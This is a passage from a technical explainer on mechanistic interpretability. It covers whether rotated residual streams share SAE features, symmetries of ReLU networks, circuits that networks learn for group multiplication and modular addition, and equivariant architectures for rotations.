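Restoring the SAE's reconstruction with a rotation does not show that the models share features. In the toy experiment, McCann also gave the SAE random Gaussian vectors with matching mean and covariance, and it explained 94 to 98 per cent of their variance. A rotation that aligned only the covariances could therefore restore most of the reconstruction, even if the individual features were unrelated.

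A stricter test is whether each SAE feature is active on the same inputs in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation of a feature's activations across models rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. In the toy model, it reached 0.27 to 0.74, compared with at least 0.96 for the SAE on its own model. The rotation therefore recovers a substantial part, but far from all, of what the features respond to.

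The toy models are not rotated copies of one another either. McCann used reorderings, rescalings and rotations to search for the best alignment of their weights. The worst-matching weight matrix still had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, against a target of 0.001 set in advance. The effects of removing individual components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between aligned models.

McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors before applying them to another model. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. The reported experiments tested only unrotated vectors, which often had the wrong effect on other models, so they don't show whether rotation fixes the problem.

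### Is the rotation random?

McCann concludes that R is a uniformly random rotation. The first piece of evidence is its distance from the identity, which follows from

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 · (sum of R's diagonal entries),

where d is the width of the stream. A random rotation's diagonal entries add up to roughly zero, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32.00 for Pythia. The measured average was 31.99. But a matrix that only reorders the neurons, leaving none in place, has a diagonal sum of exactly zero and the same distance.

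The second piece of evidence is that R's eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle like those of a random rotation. This doesn't rule out a reordering either, because a reordering that moves all 512 neurons in a single cycle has eigenvalues evenly spaced around the circle.

Only the third check separates the two cases. McCann looked for the reordering closest to R and found that it was 29.6 away, about as far as the best match to a random matrix would be. A pure reordering would give a distance of zero, and a reordering with random sign flips would give about 22.6, since about half of the entries would still match. R is therefore far from any relabelling of the axes. However, the data barely determine R in directions where the activations hardly vary, so some of its apparent randomness may come from the fit.

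This is compatible with the evidence for privileged axes in the residual stream, because Adam can give a few coordinates unusually large values in every model without giving them the same meaning in each. The earlier comparison of 12 language models also found that the original axes matched across models only slightly better than random ones. *Contravariance Theory* distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant relates two layers, from strong alignment, in which individual axes match up to scale. McCann's rotated streams show signs of weak alignment but not of strong alignment. Khosla and Williams's evidence for shared neurons is consistent with this, because the activation function applied to hidden neurons favors keeping their axes, and no such function acts on the residual stream.

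### The dictionary directions that match too well

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each model and compared the columns of their decoders, which are the directions each SAE uses to rebuild activations. At the toy's late sites and Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 98 per cent of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Without any rotation, the average best similarity there was 0.89 in the toy and 0.91 to 0.93 in Pythia. At Pythia's final layer, only 62 per cent of features had such a counterpart.

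If the directions differed by a random rotation, they should hardly match. For a random direction in 512 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. In the toy example, with 512 directions in 64 dimensions, the figure is about 0.37.

McCann's explanation is that the decoders match, while the encoder, the half of the SAE that reads activations, is fitted to a different rotation of them. But rotating the activations rotates the best encoder and the best decoder in the same way, so a random rotation should make both the encoders and the decoders differ.

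A possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Features that were rarely active would then have moved little during training, so their directions would match regardless of what the underlying models had learned. McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised. Training them from different starting weights would test this explanation, as would comparing the decoder directions again after applying R.

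Other work on SAEs makes the close match more surprising. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares 96 SAEs trained with different seeds. Many individual features rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned did reappear. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), a single direction from another seed's SAE could adequately fit only 20 per cent of decoder columns. Sparse combinations of several directions reconstructed graphs of how features influence one another with a score of 0.57, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching. High decoder similarity between separately trained models therefore needs a control for initialisation before it can count as evidence of shared features.

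### Same function, different geometry

All these comparisons use activations as evidence about computation. If two networks compute different functions, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks with the same outputs can also have very different activations, so different activations don't prove that the networks compute different functions. Theiss and colleagues worked out exactly how different the activations can be for networks with one hidden layer.

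They describe a layer by its table of inner products between activation vectors, the same table that CKA uses. Each neuron adds its own part to this table. If v lists the neuron's activations on all the inputs, its part is vvᵀ. Theiss and colleagues prove that every symmetry on their list changes the hidden features through three operations or their inverses:

- **Addition** inserts features that have no net effect on the output. A neuron may have an outgoing weight of zero, or several neurons may cancel one another.
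- **Duplication** splits a neuron into k copies that share its outgoing weight, which multiplies its part of the table by k.
- **Scaling** multiplies a neuron's activations by c and divides its outgoing weights by c, which multiplies its part by c².

The XOR networks from the first section show what these operations can do. Their inputs are −1 for off and +1 for on. The six solutions came from 1,000 training runs, 296 of which ended with almost perfect results. The network's function bends along lines parallel to the diagonal x₁ = x₂ in one of the two families and perpendicular to it in the other. Both families give the right answer on all four inputs but differ elsewhere.

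Take one network from each family:

- Network P has hidden activations ReLU(u) and ReLU(u + √2), with u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.
- Network Q has hidden activations ReLU(s + √2) and ReLU(s), with s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Now add a third neuron to P that computes 3·ReLU(s + √2) and has an outgoing weight of zero. This enlarged network, P⁺, computes exactly the same function as P. The inner products for each pair of inputs are:

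| Pair of inputs | P | Q | P⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The columns for P and Q have a correlation of −0.03. The correlation is only 0.08 between P and P⁺, which compute the same function, but 0.99 between P⁺ and Q, which compute different functions. An analyst who inferred shared computation from similar geometry would be wrong about both pairs. Deleting neurons with no outgoing weight would not solve the problem in general, because two copies of the added neuron with outgoing weights 1 and −1 would cancel in the output but still change the correlations.

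### What the function fixes

Some of the geometry depends on the function. Since ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z, each neuron contributes a bend along the line z = 0 and a straight part. Several neurons can share a bend. For each bend, we multiply the outgoing weights of each of its neurons by the length of that neuron's incoming weight vector, including the bias, and add the results to get a total β. If β is not zero, the function has that bend, and every equivalent network needs at least one neuron to produce it. Theiss and colleagues call such bends essential. They prove that their symmetries connect two ReLU networks exactly when the networks have the same β at every bend and their remaining straight and constant parts add up to the same function.

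The table of inner products therefore splits into an essential part from neurons at the essential bends and an auxiliary part from all other neurons. In P⁺, the third neuron supplies the auxiliary part, which dominates the table. Scaling can give each neuron's contribution any positive weight.

Adding neurons makes the problem worse, because networks that compute the same function can then have a wider range of correlations with a fixed reference table. This range grows until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. For P test inputs in general position, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are always enough to reach this limit. With 100 images, that is 4,949 extra neurons.

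The rule from the first section, choosing the version with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases, can remove this freedom. If a neuron's incoming weights have length p and its outgoing weights have length q, scaling changes p and q but not their product. The sum p² + q² is smallest when p = q, where it equals 2pq. Neurons with no effect on the output only add to the sum, so the rule sets their weights to zero. The auxiliary part disappears, and each essential bend enters the table with a weight equal to the size of its β, so the geometry reflects how much each bend contributes to the function.

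For ReLU, this requires two conditions. A bend can face either way, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by the straight function z. The first condition is that each β can be divided between the two orientations, in non-negative shares and using no more neurons than the network has, so that the straight parts add up correctly. The second is that only one such division exists, since otherwise the table would not be unique. Theiss and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the bends' straight parts to be linearly independent. All six XOR solutions meet both conditions, so the rule turns P⁺ back into a network with P's geometry, up to a rescaling of each neuron.

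Other reasonable rules can fail, such as minimising the squared activations plus the squared outgoing weights, which Theiss and colleagues also consider. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x − 2) and we test it only on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, where the neuron outputs zero. Multiplying its incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weight by α makes the sum 1/α². As α grows, the sum approaches zero but never reaches it, so no network minimises it.

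The results apply to networks with one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of symmetries is complete. The results still matter for a popular explanation of why different networks learn similar representations, which is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Even if a task allowed only one function, a wide network could implement it with many different geometries. The explanation therefore also needs a constraint on how the network implements the function. *Contravariance Theory* adds one by restricting its claim to minimal solutions.

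## What is found inside networks trained to multiply in a group?

Group multiplication is a good test bed for interpretability because we already know the mathematics of the task, which makes it easier to work out how a network solves it. The network receives two elements a and b of a finite group and has to output their product ab. In earlier sections, groups acted on a network's weights or activations, whereas here the network has to learn the group itself.

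The simplest case is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. This is addition modulo 12, the operation of the cyclic group with 12 elements. A harder case is S5, the group of all permutations of five objects. It has 120 elements, so its multiplication table has 14,400 entries. Researchers can run a network on every entry, and they usually train on 30 to 40 per cent of the table and test on the rest.

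A typical network turns each of its two inputs into a learned vector, passes both vectors through one ReLU layer, and outputs a number called a logit for each group element. Its answer is the element with the largest logit. These networks often show grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. The networks first memorise the training examples but fail on the rest of the multiplication table, and much later their test accuracy rises sharply.

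### Representations and characters

A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). A representation is irreducible if no smaller nonzero subspace is preserved by all its matrices. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreducible ones, or irreps, and any linear map between different irreps that commutes with the group's action is zero. The character χ(g) is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of its diagonal entries.

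The cyclic group with n elements has a representation that sends each number x to a rotation of the plane by the angle 2πkx/n, where the whole number k is the frequency. When k is strictly between 0 and n/2, the representation is irreducible, because no line through the origin maps to itself under every rotation. Its character is 2cos(2πkx/n).

The group S3 contains the six permutations of three objects. We can write each as a 3-by-3 permutation matrix, but this representation is reducible because every permutation leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. On the plane perpendicular to that vector, the permutations act as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, and this action is the standard irrep. S3 has two other irreps, both of dimension one. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation, and the sign irrep assigns −1 to permutations made of an odd number of swaps and 1 to the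 rest.

| Character in S3 | Doing nothing | Each of the 3 swaps | Each of the 2 cyclic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, here 3, 1 or 0. Subtracting the trivial irrep's trace, which is always 1, gives the last row.

A character χ(g) reaches its maximum when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Since abc⁻¹ is the identity element exactly when c = ab, a network could give each candidate c the logit χ(abc⁻¹), and no candidate would have a higher logit than the correct answer. With the sign irrep alone, half of the group, including the correct answer, would share the highest logit, while with the standard irrep only the correct answer would have it.

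### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, were the first to work out such an algorithm from a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They found that it represents each input by cosines and sines at a few frequencies, and combines them using the identities

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
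sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

where w = 2πk/113. The output weights then turn these two values into a logit cos(w(a + b − c)) for each candidate c. This is half the character of a + b − c.

For example, let us add 3 and 4 modulo 5. With k = 1, the inputs become angles of 216 and 288 degrees, with cosines −0.81 and 0.31 and sines −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which belong to an angle of 144 degrees, or two steps of 72. The logits are:

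| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | **1** | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | **1** | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | **2** | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both frequencies give the correct answer, 2, the highest score, but they differ in which wrong answers score close to it. Adding their scores raises the margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.69 to 2.5. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give a margin of only 0.0015, so a network benefits from using several.

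The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They found these by taking a Fourier transform of the input vectors along the list of 113 numbers, then measuring the length of each frequency's component across the hidden coordinates. Rotating the hidden coordinates does not change these lengths, so the frequencies cannot come from a choice of hidden axes, unlike the waves on the hidden side of the descrambled DEERNet matrices, which did.

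They also tested the interpretation by removing parts of the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. The analysis also helped to explain grokking. The loss computed from the five frequencies alone started to fall long before test accuracy rose, so the general solution formed gradually, and accuracy improved suddenly as weight decay removed the memorised solution. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated that a mechanism can be used to track training.

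### Matrices or cosets?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn to multiply in every finite group in the same way. The network would look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them in the ReLU layer, and use the output weights to compute χ(abc⁻¹). For modular addition, these matrices are rotations.

In the main S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the characters of two irreps, sign and standard, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance of the logits. The hidden layer had 7 neurons for the sign irrep, 119 for the standard irrep and 2 that were always off. The matrices ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance of the standard-irrep neurons, but removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. The researchers found similar evidence in networks trained on seven groups. These results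 show that the hidden layer contains the information in ρ(ab) and that the output depends on it, but Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment for S5 and S6 in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup H is a subset that is itself a group, and a left coset gH contains the products of one element g with every member of H. For example, in S3 the permutations that leave object 3 in place form a subgroup with two members. It has three left cosets, each containing the two permutations that send object 3 to the same position. Each right coset Hg contains the two permutations that send the same object to position 3.

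Stander and colleagues found that the inputs to almost every neuron were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. To see how this helps, suppose a neuron detects whether the product ab, which applies b first and then a, sends object 1 to position 5. This happens exactly when b sends 1 to some position p and a sends p to 5. The neuron's input from b can be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where b sends 1. Its input from a can be the negative of the value for the position that a sends to 5. The two inputs then cancel only if the positions match.

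For example, if b sends 1 to position 2 and a sends 2 to 5, the scores 2 and −2 sum to zero and the neuron stays off. If a instead sends position 4 to 5, the scores are 2 and 2, the neuron is active, and the network can rule out every permutation that sends 1 to 5. ReLU outputs zero when the sum is negative, but a second neuron with all signs reversed can detect those cases. The 25 possible pairs of start and end positions are enough to identify any permutation in S5.

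Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign irrep. They also explained why the logits still resemble characters. If the network counts the pairs on which ab and c agree, it counts the objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. In S5, that number is one more than the standard character. The two accounts therefore predict the same logits, and a correlation with characters cannot distinguish them.

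They then altered 128 trained S5 networks to test the coset account. The results matched its predictions, including the surprising prediction that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would improve the network. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only the identity, so a coset circuit is impossible.

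| Change to the network | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(x) as half of x plus half of |x|. The x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so only the |x| terms contribute to the output, whether or not the network uses cosets. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results were weak evidence for it.

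### A circuit with both properties

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and found that the two earlier accounts each described part of one structure. The matrices of an irrep can permute a finite set of vectors B. For S3, B can be the three corners of an equilateral triangle, and for the standard irrep of S5 it is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In the simplest case there is one neuron for each pair of vectors b and b′ in B, and together they give candidate z the logit

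f(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′),

where x and y are now the inputs and a is a fixed vector that all the neurons share.

Multiplying every vector in B by ρ(x) or ρ(y) only reorders the set. We can therefore rename the vectors in the sum, which gives

f(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) ReLU(a · (b − b′)).

The inputs now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is the correct answer. In that case b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ is b · b′. This product is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but ReLU is zero for those pairs, so the largest penalties disappear. For S3 with a = (1, 0.58) and one triangle corner at (1, 0), the correct answer gets a logit of 2 and the other five get 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1, whatever the inputs are.

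The formula also makes the network equivariant in each input. If we replace x by gx, the logit for each z moves to gz. The architecture doesn't guarantee this symmetry, and it holds only approximately in the trained networks because their weights only approximate the formula.

Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron's input weights are a combination of the entries of one irrep. The weights are also constant on cosets, because b · ρ(x)a depends on x only through ρ(x⁻¹)b. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has both properties exactly when it comes from such a set of vectors.

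Their account also explains why networks learn some irreps of S5 more often than others, which the earlier work left open. S5 has two faithful four-dimensional irreps, the standard one and its product with the sign irrep, and Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard one more often. The smallest set B has 5 vectors for the standard irrep and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The six-dimensional irrep needs 20 vectors and therefore 400 neurons. The 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained had only 128 neurons each, and none learned this irrep.

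### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on all 14,400 inputs, which requires no understanding. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Theirs has four steps:

- Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
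- Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer. Because of equivariance, this is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
- For each input, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
- Count the inputs for which this limit is smaller than the margin. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

For example, if the margin is 4 and the logits can shift the comparison by at most 3, the real answer must be correct. If they could shift it by 5, the input would not count toward the guarantee. A wrong explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the third step measures the distance to the real weights.

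The proof is a stricter test than finding a pattern, because everything the explanation leaves out counts as possible error. An analyst can find cosines, characters or cosets in a network and still miss other parts that affect its answers. All of the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both the irrep pattern and the coset pattern, but the proof succeeded for only about half of them.

The bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and the time saved grows with the size of the group. These times exclude the search for the explanation, which Wu and colleagues ran several times per network, keeping the version that gave the best bound. A proof based on cosets alone gave a bound of zero for every network. The coset account could still be correct, because Wu and colleagues had to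 assume the worst about everything it leaves unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

Running every input showed that the other 55 networks were also almost perfectly accurate. For 45 of them, Wu and colleagues found that the weights did not fit their formula, and the bound was essentially zero. In some, the vector a differed between neurons, so the renaming step fails. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In others, the neurons did not cover all the pairs b and b′. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, but they do not know how. The remaining ten or so fitted the formula but were too far from the idealised network for a bound of 95 per cent.

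The account also describes a smaller share of the networks trained on other groups. It failed to describe 48 per cent of those trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, and 78 per cent of those trained on A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects.

### Does one algorithm cover all these networks?

Researchers have described different circuits even for modular addition. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues distinguished the "clock", which adds the two angles as above, from the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction of the average angle, so it contains information about the sum. But if the two points are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

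*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both circuits are versions of one algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets us identify a number modulo 6 from its remainders after division by 2 and by 3. If the remainders are 1 and 2, the number must be 5. Each remainder specifies a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

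A prime modulus has no such factors, but McCracken and colleagues show that neurons can use approximate cosets instead. For example, a neuron computing cos(2π · 2x/7) is positive for x = 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours when counting in steps of four modulo 7. Neurons with other frequencies are positive on other sets, and the network outputs the candidate that fits them all best.

They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives six random frequencies at least a 90 per cent chance of producing a margin above 0.6. They found logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and ordinary feed-forward networks. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors instead learn every available frequency.

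This account unifies the circuits by leaving out how the network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. An analyst therefore can't use it to determine which of the two a given network contains. Its extension to all groups is still a conjecture. Wu and colleagues' formula is more specific but covers fewer networks.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture and data learned different irreps, and different numbers of them, depending on their random starting weights. The learning rule matters too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks that learned addition modulo 31 under different learning rules. Two of them relied on a small set of frequencies, but one spread the computation over more frequencies than the other.

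### What training selects

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to add with cosines and sines does not explain why training finds this solution. It also notes that starting an analysis by splitting the weights into frequencies assumes that frequencies are relevant, so it tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data instead.

A calculation in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows why one frequency can take over a neuron. Suppose the activation function squares its input, and the neuron's input weights contain a wave of frequency k with amplitude α and phase φ. Early in training, the gradient pushes the output weight for candidate j in proportion to

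α² cos(2πkj/p + 2φ),

where p is the modulus. A wave with twice the amplitude therefore gets four times the push, so a small initial advantage tends to grow. The phase doubles because the two inputs each contribute φ.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend this to every finite group. They prove that, from almost any random start, training moves each neuron towards a single non-trivial irrep and its complex conjugate. If the group is commutative, each neuron learns the irrep with the initial advantage, and every non-trivial irrep is equally likely to have it, so a wide enough network will contain all of them.

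For larger irreps, a matrix describes how a neuron's weights depend on the entries of ρ. He and colleagues prove that this matrix approaches rank one, a form that two vectors determine, and that the matrix for the output weights becomes a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed both properties in trained ReLU networks, so the theorem accounts for part of their formula. For non-commutative groups, however, the theorem describes neurons one at a time and does not explain why they would share a vector a or use a complete set B.

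The theorem also assumes that the activation function squares its input and that training uses the entire multiplication table. Because of the second assumption, it cannot explain why networks trained on 40 per cent of the table get the rest right.

### Tasks without a known group

Researchers had unusual advantages in these studies. They knew the group, could list its irreps and all 156 subgroups of S5, and could test every input. Even so, two teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed about its algorithm, and a third team found that neither account was complete. Stander and colleagues expect real models to be even harder to interpret.

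An analyst who doesn't know the group would have to search for a suitable one before knowing which irreps to look for, and most tasks may not have one. The irreps of the cyclic group with six elements and those of S3, a different group, can each express any function on a list of six items, so being able to write the weights in terms of a group's irreps is not evidence that the group is the right choice. The evidence for a group is that a few of its irreps are enough and that removing them damages the network.

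The short proofs also depend on the group. They need only one run of the idealised network because the group's symmetry relates every pair of inputs to every other pair. No known symmetry relates all the sentences a language model might receive, so a proof about such a model would need some other way to cover many inputs at once. Nanda and colleagues also note that larger models use many more circuits, and that their analysis of one small network on one task took a lot of manual work.

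## What does building symmetry into a network fix about its features?

The networks that learned to multiply in a group had to discover its structure during training. For other tasks, engineers know a relevant group in advance and can build it into the layers. A slide of tissue has no correct way up, for example, and turning a molecule does not change its energy. A layer can be built to be equivariant to these transformations whatever values its weights take, so we know before training starts how its features will transform.

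### Four rotated copies of a filter

An ordinary convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and takes its inner product with the pixels at each position. Shifting the image shifts the responses, but turning the image does not just turn them, because a filter for horizontal edges does not respond to vertical ones. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this by applying each filter in four orientations. For an image f and a filter ψ, the response is

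[f ⋆ ψ](g) = sum over all pixels y of f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where g combines a shift with zero, one, two or three quarter-turns. All four copies share one set of weights.

Suppose the filter is [1, 1; −1, −1], which responds to brightness above darkness. We apply it to a 2-by-2 patch of pixels, then turn the patch anticlockwise and apply it again:

| Copy of the filter | Response to [5, 4; 1, 0] | Response to the turned patch, [4, 0; 5, 1] |
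|---|---|---|
| Original, [1, 1; −1, −1] | 8 | −2 |
| One quarter-turn, [1, −1; 1, −1] | 2 | 8 |
| Two quarter-turns, [−1, −1; 1, 1] | −8 | 2 |
| Three quarter-turns, [−1, 1; −1, 1] | −2 | −8 |

Turning the patch moves each response down one row and the last one to the top. Any activation function that acts on each neuron separately commutes with this reordering. After ReLU, the responses are (8, 2, 0, 0) before the turn and (0, 8, 2, 0) after it.

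In later layers, the input consists of four maps, one per orientation. A filter has weights for each map, and turning the filter rotates these weights in space and moves them to the next map. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes the resulting channels as coming in groups of four, or eight if reflections are included. To classify a slide, the network combines the orientations in its last layer, for example by taking the maximum, which is 8 for both patches above. Cohen and Welling keep the hidden layers equivariant instead of invariant because invariant features cannot show whether the parts of an object have the right relative orientation.

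This construction reduces the work of interpretation, since an analyst who understands one channel also understands the other three in its group. It doesn't determine which pattern the filter detects or which copy comes first. Starting from a rotated copy gives the same four channels, shifted cyclically.

Combining the four responses r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₃ after ReLU gives features with simpler rules:

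| Combination | Before the turn | After the turn | Effect of a quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ | 10 | 10 | None |
| r₀ − r₁ + r₂ − r₃ | 6 | −6 | Changes sign |
| (r₀ − r₂, r₁ − r₃) | (8, 2) | (−2, 8) | Turns by 90 degrees |

These are irreducible representations (irreps) of the group of quarter-turns, the smallest pieces its action splits into. *E(2)-Equivariant Graph Planning for Navigation* (2023) connects the two descriptions by showing that a convolution over quarter-turns is equivalent to a steerable convolution, a layer whose features transform according to a chosen representation.

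### Scalars, vectors and Schur's lemma

Networks for molecules and materials often store their features directly as irreps of 3D rotations. *The Price of Freedom* (2025) labels these irreps by a degree l = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where degree l has 2l + 1 components. Degree 0 is a scalar, such as energy, which rotation leaves unchanged. Degree 1 is a vector, such as a force, which turns with the molecule. Designers choose how many channels of each type to use. For example, *XANE(3)* (2026), a model that predicts X-ray absorption spectra, uses 128 scalars, 40 vectors and 20 features of degree 2, or 348 numbers in all.

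Schur's lemma determines which linear layers can connect such features. An equivariant linear map between two different irreps is zero, and one from an irrep to itself is either zero or invertible. Over the complex numbers, the only equivariant maps from an irrep to itself are multiples of the identity. Over the real numbers, there are sometimes others. For example, every matrix [a, −b; b, a] commutes with quarter-turns of the plane, and these are the same blocks that remain in attention with RoPE. For rotations in three dimensions, the only such maps are multiples of the identity, even over the real numbers.

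We can check this for vectors with a few rotations. Let M be a 3-by-3 matrix that commutes with all of them. A half-turn about the first axis is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, −1 and −1. Since M commutes with it, M₁₂ = −M₁₂, so M₁₂ is zero. In the same way, half-turns about the three axes make every other off-diagonal entry zero. A rotation that sends each axis to the next then makes the three diagonal entries equal, so M = cI.

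*A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) uses the lemma to construct the most general equivariant linear layer. The layer learns only one matrix for each type of feature, which mixes the channels of that type. Manolache and Niepert (2026), in *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate*, write the block for degree l as W_l ⊗ I, so the same mixing weights apply to all 2l + 1 components. An unconstrained layer from *XANE(3)*'s set of features to another set of the same size would have 348² = 121,104 weights. If all channels of one degree count as the same type, an equivariant layer has 128² + 40² + 20² = 18,384.

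Such a network also needs nonlinear steps, but applying ReLU to a vector's three coordinates would break the symmetry because ReLU does not commute with rotations. A common alternative is the tensor product, which multiplies features together. Multiplying the coordinates of two vectors gives nine products, which split into a scalar (the inner product), a vector (the cross product) and a feature of degree 2. *MANDALA* (2026), a framework for predicting matrices that describe electronic structure, fixes these angular rules analytically and learns only the coefficients, which depend on the pair of orbitals and their chemical environment.

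### Two vector channels

Suppose a layer has two vector channels, v₁ and v₂, as both input and output. An unconstrained linear map would have 36 weights, but the equivariant one has four:

u₁ = a v₁ + b v₂, u₂ = c v₁ + d v₂.

Now suppose that v₁ = (1, 0, 0) points towards a neighbouring atom and v₂ = (0, 2, 0) is the local electric field. We could store their sum and difference instead:

| | First channel | Second channel | Lengths |
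|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 1 and 2 |
| Original, after a quarter-turn about the third axis | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | 1 and 2 |
| Mixed | (1, 2, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | 2.24 and 2.24 |
| Mixed, after the same turn | (−2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 and 2.24 |

The original and mixed versions both contain two vectors that rotate with the molecule, so no test of equivariance can distinguish the versions. In the original, one channel represents a direction and the other a field, while each mixed channel represents a combination of the two. If the next operation is linear, it can undo the mixing, so the two versions can belong to networks that compute the same function.

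Any invertible m-by-m matrix can mix m channels of the same type. Schur's lemma therefore gives the size of the remaining ambiguity as well as the number of weights. For the 348 numbers in *XANE(3)*, the changes of coordinates that respect the types form an 18,384-dimensional family, compared with 121,104 dimensions without the types. The symmetry determines that a channel is a vector, but not which physical quantity it represents.

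Other parts of the network can reduce this freedom. If the next step multiplies each vector by a nonlinear function of its length, a later layer generally can't undo mixing done before that step, just as it generally can't undo mixing of neurons before a ReLU. Training with Adam, which Manolache and Niepert describe as the common choice for equivariant networks, may also favour particular channels because Adam's updates depend on the coordinates.

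### Are the features of scientific models easier to interpret?

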